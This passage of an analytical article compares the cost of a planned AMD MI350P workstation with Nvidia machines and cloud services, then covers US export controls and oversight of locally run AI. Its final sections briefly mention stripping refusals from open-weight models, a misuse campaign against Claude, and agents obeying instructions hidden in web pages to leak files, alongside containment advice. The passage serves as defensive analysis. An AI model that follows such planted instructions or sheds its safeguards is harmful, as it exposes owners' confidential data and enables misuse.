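The first row is from Justine's receipt and the second from Newegg's listing for a four-module V-COLOR kit. The refurbisher's price comes from xByte's *Dell 256GB 8Rx4 DDR5 ECC RDIMM 4800 MT/s*, and the last two from SHI's *256GB DDR5-6400 ECC RDIMM* and *DELL 256GB DDR5-6400 RDIMM 4RX4 1.1V*. SHI's figures are list prices, and a company buying many modules would expect a discount, but even at a third off Axiom's price, 2 TB would still cost more than $100,000.

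The largest modules are expensive partly because they are hard to make. Micron's new 256 GB module stacks several memory chips and connects them with through-silicon vias, tiny vertical wires that pass through the chips (Micron, 2026). HBM uses the same technique, but a 64 GB module can be made without it.

The next table combines these prices with three possible prices for the card. It uses assumed prices of $12,000 for the processor and $5,000 for the remaining parts, and leaves out any profit for the builder.

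| Price per card | Two cards, 512 GB | Four cards, 512 GB | Two cards, 2 TB | Four cards, 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (early guess) | $72,000 | $112,000 | $216,000 | $256,000 |
| $41,000 (HPE's price without its mark-up) | $114,000 | $196,000 | $258,000 | $340,000 |
| $97,000 (HPE's price at Connection) | $226,000 | $419,000 | $370,000 | $564,000 |

The middle row seems the most reasonable for planning, though it depends on a mark-up taken from a different card. By its figures, the configuration with AMD's advertised 2.6 TB of memory would cost about $340,000, more than twice Udinmwen's estimate. A reader who trusts the DGX Station comparison more could assume $34,000 per card instead, which lowers the four-card totals by $28,000.

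These prices date from May to September 2026, and memory has probably become more expensive since. The market research firm TrendForce, in *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), expected contract prices for server memory to rise by 13% to 18% in the third quarter. That increase would add $21,000 to $29,000 to the price of the Axiom modules if sellers passed it on in full.

### The memory shortage

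A year and a half ago, system memory would have been a small part of the price. Justine paid $2,776 for 512 GB in July 2025, about a quarter of the price of the processor. By May 2026, the same amount of memory cost more than the processor. In the sum above, 2 TB makes up half the price of the two-card machine, and at list prices over 60%, even with cards at $41,000.

DDR5 modules and HBM both consist of DRAM chips and compete for the same factory capacity. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* describes how this competition raised HBM prices. In May 2025, when Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 HBM purchases with the three main manufacturers, buyers still had enough bargaining power to get lower prices than in 2025. In the third quarter, companies installed AI servers faster than expected, and the large cloud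 firms began stocking up on DDR5 too. DDR5 became so profitable that manufacturers had less reason to make HBM at the old prices, so HBM prices also rose.

Contract prices for conventional DRAM were expected to rise by 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). StorageNewsletter's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* forecasts a rise of more than 60% for server memory in the first quarter of 2026. Together with the third-quarter forecast, these increases would multiply the price by at least 2.6, even if prices had not changed in the second quarter.

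The memory shortage is fairly small. In *Forecast*, a study from the research firm Gartner, Pant (2026) expected supply to fall 6.3% short of demand in 2026 and prices to rise by 125%. A cloud company will pay almost anything for the memory it needs to finish an expensive AI server, so prices have to rise until other buyers cut back. Pant expected phone and PC makers to use 7% less memory than they otherwise would have.

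Small buyers have done worse than these averages. The retail price of 512 GB of memory rose more than fivefold between Justine's purchase and May 2026, whereas several American cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements that cap what suppliers can charge them. Renting from a cloud service therefore means using hardware whose owner bought memory on much better terms than a Halo Station buyer can get at retail.

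Price rises had slowed by summer. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) says phone and PC makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. But the Halo Station is due in 2027, when TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to be several times higher, according to *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (NewMaxx, 2026). Each extra $10 per gigabyte would add $1,440 to the cost of making an MI350P and $5,760 to that of a four-card machine. AMD may have bought its HBM in advance, and Nvidia faces the same market, so the increase wouldn't necessarily put AMD at a disadvantage.

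Storage has become more expensive too. According to a forecast in I-Connect007, business SSD prices would rise 53% to 58% in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Fast drives for several 500 GB models once cost a few hundred dollars and will probably cost more now.

### What an owner loses with 512 GB

Buying less DDR5 is the easiest way to make the Halo Station cheaper. Eight 64 GB modules would still fill all eight memory channels, and would save about $35,000 compared with the early guess for 2 TB, or $144,000 compared with Axiom's list price. The DDR5-5600 modules in the table would lower the peak bandwidth from 410 to 358 GB/s, which hardly matters when the model is in HBM.

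AMD used eight 64 GB modules when it tested the Threadripper against an Intel processor. With that 512 GB, the four-card version would have 1,088 GB of memory in total, about 1.5 times as much as a DGX Station instead of 3.4 times.

Most of the models that suit the machine would run just as well. GLM-5.3 in MXFP4 fits entirely on four cards, and the lookup tables of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which take up a little under 200 GB, fit easily in 512 GB. Even the two-card version could hold Kimi K2.7 Code by putting about half of it in DDR5.

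With 512 GB of system memory instead of 2 TB, the owner could no longer run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs 1,490 GB, though four cards could only have run it at about 11 tokens per second. The smaller memory would limit full fine-tuning more. At 12 bytes per parameter in system memory, 512 GB is enough for about 43 billion parameters, barely more than the 36 billion that four cards could train without using DDR5. A team that doesn't plan to train large models or keep a library of them in memory has little reason to pay for 2 TB. It could add memory later, but with every slot full it would have to replace its existing modules.

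### What Nvidia's machines cost

When the first DGX Stations reached the market in March 2026, most manufacturers published no prices and asked customers to contact sales, according to ServeTheHome. MSI's version launched at $84,999. By late August it cost $99,999 on Newegg, according to 0dev's *MSI Launches $99,999 XpertStation WS300 AI Workstation with NVIDIA GB300*. 0dev is an obscure site, but its figure is close to the $100,000 that Central Computers, an established shop, listed for Gigabyte's version in May in *Gigabyte W775-V10-L01 AI Workstation NVIDIA GB300 Grace 72 Core CPU*.

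Other sellers charge much more for nearly the same hardware. In May, Newegg's *Supermicro GPU ARS-511GD-NB-LCC, Super AI Station with NVIDIA GB300* listed Supermicro's machine at $125,990, and Ace Computers' *MSI XpertStation WS300* listed MSI's from $136,349. HP's version starts at $132,000. All use the same Nvidia motherboard, so the higher prices mostly cover drives, support and the seller's margin. The Halo Station's price could vary just as much between manufacturers.

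The other alternative is a workstation with several RTX PRO 6000 cards, which have 96 GB each. According to TechSpot, the price per card has more than doubled, from $7,600 for pre-orders in early 2025 to about $8,500 a month later and $16,000 in August 2026. Tom's Hardware had reported the previous increase only in June, in *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250*. The $16,000 price still applied on 26 September, when Parvez (2026) used it in *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers*.

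The table compares the machines by price per unit of accelerator memory and, in the last column, price per unit of memory bandwidth. The AMD machines and the RTX workstation are all assumed to have the same Threadripper, 512 GB of DDR5 and $5,000 of other parts.

| Machine | Estimated price | GPU memory | Per gigabyte | Per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Station | $100,000 | 252 GB | $397 | $14,100 |
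| Four RTX PRO 6000s | $96,000 | 384 GB | $250 | $13,300 |
| Halo Station, two cards at $20,000 | $72,000 | 288 GB | $249 | $9,000 |
| Halo Station, two cards at $41,000 | $114,000 | 288 GB | $395 | $14,200 |
| Halo Station, four cards at $20,000 | $112,000 | 576 GB | $194 | $7,000 |
| Halo Station, four cards at $41,000 | $196,000 | 576 GB | $340 | $12,200 |

With cards at $41,000, the two-card Halo Station costs almost the same per gigabyte as the DGX Station. The four-card version is 14% cheaper because it spreads the cost of the processor and DDR5 over more HBM. If AMD could sell the cards for $20,000, its machine would have a large advantage. At HPE's price, the four-card version would cost $728 per gigabyte, and few people would consider it.

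The RTX workstation looks cheap by this measure, but its four cards can't hold the larger models. GLM-5.3 takes up about 400 GB in MXFP4, slightly more than the cards have, and Kimi K2.7 Code needs far more. Six cards would match the Halo Station's 576 GB for about $128,000, but six double-width cards don't fit in the seven slots of an ordinary workstation board. For a model of 200 or 300 GB, the RTX machine is well worth considering. A buyer could also save several thousand dollars by choosing a processor with fewer cores.

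Dollars per gigabyte also leaves out the advantage of having all the fast memory on one GPU, as the DGX Station does. That advantage is worth paying for if the model fits in that memory, but worth much less otherwise.

### The cost of a token

The cost of running a model on one's own machine is

cost per token = (price ÷ years of use + yearly electricity and upkeep) ÷ tokens per year.

An early guess puts the four-card version at $141,000, or $47,000 a year over three years. Running at full load all year, the machine would use about 27,600 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $4,100 at 15 cents each and bring the total to roughly $50,000 a year. With cards at $41,000 each and 512 GB of DDR5, the total would be about $70,000 a year.

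Electricity is a small part of either total. Even at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a price more typical of Germany, it would add only another $4,100. Staff time could easily cost more. One day a month from an engineer at $800 a day adds $9,600 a year, and borrowing to buy the machine would add several thousand more. AMD (2026) promises a "low total cost per token" for the MI350P but publishes no figure.

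The number of tokens matters far more than any of this:

| Use of the four-card version | Output tokens per year | Cost per million at $50,000 a year | At $70,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, 18,600 tokens/s all year | 587 billion | $0.09 | $0.12 |
| 1,000 tokens/s all year | 31.5 billion | $1.60 | $2.20 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, 340 tokens/s all year | 10.7 billion | $4.70 | $6.50 |
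| Kimi K2.7 Code, 180 tokens/s all year | 5.7 billion | $8.80 | $12.30 |
| 100 tokens/s all year | 3.2 billion | $16 | $22 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, 340 tokens/s in office hours | 2.4 billion | $20 | $29 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, 180 tokens/s in office hours | 1.3 billion | $39 | $54 |

The Kimi speeds are the earlier, somewhat optimistic estimates for four simultaneous users. Office hours means eight hours a day on 250 days, or 23% of the year. The first row uses Liqid's measurement of one MI350P, multiplied by four.

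A rate of 1,000 tokens per second is plausible for a medium-sized model with many users, but probably not for Kimi, because the cards lack the memory to serve enough people at once. Few teams keep four agents writing around the clock, seven days a week. An owner who uses the machine like an ordinary office computer would pay $20 or more per million tokens for the kind of model AMD advertises.

Measured speeds allow a similar calculation for the DGX Station. Spreading its $100,000 price over three years and adding about $2,100 a year for electricity gives an annual cost of $35,400. StorageReview got 4,801 tokens per second from MiniMax M2.7 with 128 users, which works out to 23 cents per million tokens if the machine runs at that speed all year. GLM-5.2, most of which fits in the GPU's memory, reached only 139 tokens per second with 32 users, so a million tokens would cost about $8, or 35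 times as much. Some of that difference comes from the number of users and the model's greater size, but a buyer should work out the cost for a particular model before looking at any average.

### Against a cloud service

Huynh's keynote figure for Claude Sonnet 5 works out at 9 euros per million output tokens. If that is roughly $10, $50,000 buys 5 billion tokens a year. To match that, a Halo Station would have to generate 159 tokens per second around the clock. Kimi could reach that rate on the earlier estimates, but the machine would have little idle time, and the buyer would be getting Kimi's answers instead of Claude's.

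The fairer comparison is with a company that hosts the same open-weight model, and it is harder for AMD to win. Many companies can host the same model, so they have to compete on price. They can also spread their hardware costs over more users. In AMD's July test, four MI355Xs running Kimi generated a total of about 470 tokens per second for four users and about 2,460 for 128 users. A host with enough customers can run at the higher rate, so each dollar of hardware produces about five times as many tokens. The owner of a Halo Station can't do this, because four MI350Ps don't have room for 128 such conversations, and most teams wouldn't have 128 requests to send at once.

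Cloud prices have a second part that helps the owner's case. Hosts usually charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and agents read a great deal. Suppose a host charges $3 per million output tokens and 60 cents per million input tokens, and that an agent reads eight tokens for each one it writes, the ratio in AMD's test. Each million output tokens then really costs

$3 + 8 × $0.60 = $7.80.

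At that price, $50,000 a year buys 6.4 billion output tokens and the prompts behind them. To break even, the Halo Station would have to generate 203 tokens per second all year, which is near the bottom of the range estimated for Kimi. If the team worked only in office hours, the machine would need to generate 890 tokens per second, which Kimi is very unlikely to reach. Agents often resend the same files at every step, so discounts for text the host has already processed would raise both figures.

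A buyer can repeat this calculation using prices on the day of purchase. The important figures are the numbers of input and output tokens the team uses in a typical month, and both are on its existing cloud bill.

### Against a rented server

Renting accelerators by the hour gives customers more control than paying per token, because they choose the model and settings and don't share the hardware during the rental. At $50,000 a year, a four-card Halo Station costs $5.71 per hour if it runs around the clock, or $25 per hour if it runs only during office hours.

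The nearest rented equivalent is a pair of MI355Xs, which together have the same 576 GB of HBM and 16 TB/s of bandwidth as four MI350Ps. By this arithmetic, a team that works day and night would save money by renting only if each MI355X cost less than $2.86 per hour. For a team that rents only during office hours, the limit is $12.50. If owning cost $70,000 a year, the limits would be about $4 and $17.50. The rented chips would also exchange data faster because they are directly linked.

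Some providers rent these chips only in servers of eight, which would raise the cost for a small team. Others charge for storing the weights between sessions, and loading 500 GB from remote storage every morning can be slow. These drawbacks would have to be very expensive to justify buying a machine that sits idle for 77% of the year.

### Reasons to own one anyway

MSI (2026) advertises its DGX Station as a way to lower recurring cloud costs and keep control of proprietary models and data. AMD similarly promotes the MI350P as having no "ongoing per-token charges". Many buyers will care more about the control than the savings.

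A law firm that generates 500 million output tokens a year would pay a cloud service about $3,900 at the illustrative price of $7.80 per million. A Halo Station at $50,000 a year would cost about $46,000 more, and the firm would be paying that difference for privacy and guaranteed access. A firm whose clients forbid it to send documents to outsiders may find that reasonable, because its alternative is to do without AI.

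An organization that wants to keep its documents in the building should consider cheaper machines. AMD's small Ryzen AI Halo costs $3,999 and runs GPT-OSS 120B, and a workstation with one or two RTX cards could serve several people at once. The Threadripper Halo Station makes sense only if the smaller models that run on these machines are not good enough for the work.

Cloud companies can partly answer the privacy argument by using processors and accelerators that keep data encrypted while they work on it, so that the company operating the server cannot read it. AMD promises this for the MI350P when it is paired with one of its EPYC server processors. AMD doesn't mention the Threadripper, but the feature is most useful when somebody else has the hardware. Some customers will accept this protection, but others have contracts or rules that exclude any outside server.

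Owners also benefit from guaranteed access. AMD's brochure describes the supply of AI computing power as constrained, and an owner never has to wait for a provider to have free capacity. A host can also raise its prices or withdraw a model that a team relies on, while weights stored on the owner's drive stay the same until the owner changes them.

But a single machine can break down. Connection lists the HPE card with a three-year warranty, but that helps little if replacements are out of stock, and the listing showed the card as temporarily unavailable. A cloud customer whose provider has a fault can often switch to another the same afternoon. A firm that depends on its Halo Station would need a cloud service or a second machine in reserve, and many of the firms with the strictest privacy rules couldn't use the cloud.

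### How the hardware ages

Three years is a guess at the machine's useful life. It would probably keep working for longer, and spreading $141,000 over five years instead of three would lower the yearly cost by almost $19,000. But AMD plans to release the MI500 series in 2027, and newer chips usually allow cloud companies to produce tokens more cheaply. If cloud prices halved every year, the bills avoided over three years would add up to

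1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 years' worth at today's prices.

A machine that seemed to pay for itself in three years at constant prices would then recover only 58% of its cost. Better software could partly offset this by speeding up the owner's machine too, as it sped up Kimi on the MI355X.

Lately, though, hardware has gained value with age. A new RTX PRO 6000 cost twice as much in August 2026 as in early 2025, and Justine's memory would have cost five times its original price to replace. As long as the shortage lasts, an owner who changes their mind can probably sell the parts for a good price. The Halo Station's liquid-cooled cards may be harder to sell because they won't fit the air-cooled servers that most other MI350P customers use.

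Buyers risk paying peak prices for memory. If memory returned to its July 2025 price, 512 GB would lose about $12,000 in value, which is manageable for a machine of this kind. A buyer who had paid Axiom's list price for 2 TB could lose well over $100,000 on the DDR5 alone.

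## Export controls and oversight of AI run outside the cloud

Some buyers will need a US export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced AI chips, and both AMD's MI350P and Nvidia's GB300 are well above its limits. A German engineering firm could normally buy a machine with either chip without a licence, but a Chinese firm would need one and probably wouldn't get it.

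### How BIS rates a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does in the companies' specifications. The rating excludes speeds that depend on sparsity. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same rating at both lengths.

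The main threshold for a licence has long been 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. AMD lists 2,300 trillion for the MI350P, so its rating at 8 bits is

2,300 × 8 = 18,400,

nearly four times the threshold. The 6-bit rating is higher still, because the card handles 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones.

| Number format | MI350P, TFLOPS | MI350P, TPP | GB300, TFLOPS | GB300, TPP |
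|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,150 | 18,400 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit | 2,300 | 18,400 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 6-bit | 4,600 | 27,600 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| 4-bit | 4,600 | 18,400 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

(The GB300's speeds at 16, 8 and 6 bits are half the figures that NVIDIA gives with sparsity.)

Under the rule's technical notes, a chip that supports several formats is rated by its highest result. The MI350P's rating is therefore 27,600, unless BIS disregards the 6-bit format. A Chinese buyer needs a licence at either rating, but whether BIS grants it could depend on which rating applies.

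### Why a finished workstation needs the same licence

AMD and its partners can't avoid the rules by selling the cards inside a computer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which introduced the controls, covers the restricted chips under entry 3A090 of the control list and computers that contain them under 4A090. The classification depends on the rating of each chip, not their sum, so the two-card and four-card versions of the Halo Station would be in the same class.

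Exporters often classify computers under other entries, for example because of their encryption features. In 2023, BIS therefore added paragraphs for products with restricted chips to nine other entries, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Assembling the machine in Taiwan wouldn't avoid the controls either, because US rules also cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

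BIS has been more lenient with powerful chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards. AMD would have difficulty claiming the same treatment for the MI350P, which its brochure advertises for "existing data centers".

Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on where it is and who owns it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement has applied since 19 November 2026 to three groups of countries on US lists, one of which is countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

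Guidance from BIS (2026) extends the licence requirement to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever their offices are. The Berlin branch of a Chinese carmaker would therefore need a licence for a Halo Station, even though a German firm in the same city would not.

### Could a Chinese buyer get a licence?

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse such applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for some of them. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

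The GB300 fails both tests, with a TPP of 60,000 and a bandwidth of 7,100 GB/s. The MI350P passes on bandwidth, at about 4,000 GB/s, but fails on TPP if the 6-bit format counts. It may also be ineligible because the summary of the January rule limits the new policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and AMD introduced the MI350P months later. The amended regulation itself doesn't contain that condition, so AMD could argue that it doesn't apply.

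Even if the MI350P qualified, the conditions would fit a workstation poorly. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a manufacturer in Taiwan couldn't use it to ship directly to Shanghai. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment, and the applicant has to describe the buyer's physical security, which is harder for a desktop tower than for a guarded data centre. For each product, the total computing performance of the chips sent to China and Macau also can't exceed half the total that American customers have received.

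The applicant must also show that the exports won't delay any American order. That could be the hardest condition to meet, given that customers wanted every MI350P, leaving none for ServeTheHome to borrow.

### Using a workstation from abroad

A Chinese company could also rent time on a machine in another country. Until November, US export controls didn't stop data centres from offering this, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

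With BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency began to require a licence for chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply a lot of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what everyone else calls AI, because of an executive order.) The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. A four-card Halo Station has

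4 × 27,600 = 110,400,

so it would take 109 of them to exceed the threshold. It would take 201 DGX Stations. A German firm that let a Chinese partner log in to its one Halo Station would be far below the limit, though other rules, such as those on military users, might still apply.

### Proposals to check where chips are

Smugglers can evade export licensing by buying chips in a country where buyers don't need a licence. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, describes the smuggling as large-scale and examines location checks as a remedy. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require these checks. As introduced in May 2025, it covered chips in entry 3A090 and computers in 4A090, so it would apply to both machines unless a later draft has narrowed the definition.

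*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism on any covered product that goes to a foreign country. This would affect the German firm too, even though it needs no licence. If Congress passes the bill this December, the deadline would fall in December 2027, around the time AMD plans to sell the Halo Station.

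The department could use several methods, including inspections, statements from the company and location signals from the chip. A location signal usually works by timing how long the chip takes to reply to a message from a server in a known place. The chip returns a code that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km away. A reply that fast to a server in Frankfurt would prove that the machine was not in China.

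The timing method conflicts with one of the main reasons to buy a Halo Station. An organisation that handles secret documents may want to keep the machine offline, where it can't respond to the timing checks. Inspections would avoid that problem, but inspecting thousands of offices with one tower each would cost much more per chip than inspecting a data centre with thousands of accelerators. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of unannounced ones, which would give a dishonest owner time to move the hardware. That weakness matters more for a tower that fits in a van than for a rack that needs its own cooling system.

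The industry disagrees about whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and his account doesn't cover AMD.

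The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding tighter limits on chip sales to China to the same bill. Nvidia's and AMD's large machines already need a licence for sale to China, so new limits would affect them mainly by ending case-by-case review.

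### What changes when nobody hosts the model

Location checks would show where a Halo Station is but not what its owner does with it. A company that hosts a model can keep logs, refuse requests and close accounts. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It closed the group's accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities.

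Nobody could have done this if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own hardware. AMD doesn't see what its customers type and can't refuse a request. The model's developer can't withdraw a downloaded copy, or repair it if researchers later find a dangerous flaw.

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but this offers limited protection because anyone with the weights and enough skill can train the refusals away and share the altered model. Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, it trained a version of the 120-billion-parameter model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. Even that version did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. The result is reassuring about that model, but it doesn't carry over to the much stronger open-weight models of late 2026, whose developers would each have to run a similar test.

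Running AI locally therefore does remove one way to detect misuse. A cloud company sees requests from many customers and can spot the same attack coming from several accounts, but on private machines the first sign of misuse may be the damage it causes. The speed of one workstation does not limit a determined user very much either. At the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.7 Code, a four-card Halo Station could generate between 16 and 29 million tokens a day.

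One argument for local AI is privacy, which AMD already uses as a selling point. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models partly because many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they can't send to closed-model vendors. Another argument is independence, since no foreign government can switch off a model that runs on the owner's hardware.

Defenders also need these models. A bank that wants AI to search its software for security holes may not want any outside company to know what it finds. Its security team may also have to study malicious programs, and a hosted model might refuse to help because it can't distinguish the team from attackers.

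An organisation that moves to local AI can also record every prompt and every action its agents take, and keep those records as long as it likes. A court or regulator could ask for them later, as with any other company record. This does not help with owners who intend harm, because they would keep no logs.

The Halo Station changes this situation very little. The open-weight models it could run are already available on company servers and rented accelerators, and a machine that probably costs more than $100,000 won't bring in many new users. Somebody who wants an altered model for a crime could rent hardware for a few hours, or use a smaller model on a $3,999 computer. Renting leaves more of a trail, because the host usually has a name and a payment record. The host can also end the rental, even if it never reads the prompts. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no such host,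 whether the computer is a Halo Station or any other machine that can run the model.

BIS also seems to consider machines of this size a lesser concern. The agency says it worries that hostile governments could use AI for weapons and espionage, yet it applied the remote-access rule only to computing power equal to more than a hundred Halo Stations. For misuse by individuals, a developer's decision to release a model's weights matters more than later limits on hardware, which can't recall weights already released.

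### Keeping local agents contained

Most owners are more likely to be harmed by an agent's mistakes than by a deliberate attack by its user. An agent left running overnight might delete the wrong folder, or follow an instruction hidden in a web page and send a confidential file to the stranger who wrote it. No cloud company is monitoring the agent, so the owner has to limit what it can do.

Nvidia's DGX Station datasheet lists NemoClaw, an open-source set of programs for running the always-on AI assistant OpenClaw "more safely with a single command". Nvidia gives no measure of how much safer it is. The DGX Station can also split its GPU into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and computing cores. This separates users' work, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a file it has permission to change.

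AMD's brochure for the MI350P describes tools for sharing the cards among teams but none for containing agents. Halo Station owners could still get much of the protection from ordinary Linux software. The engineer with the confidential test report, for example, could run her agent in a virtual machine that contains only a copy of the report and has no internet connection. Her firm could store the agent's logs on another computer, where the agent can't alter them, and require her approval before any result leaves the virtual machine.
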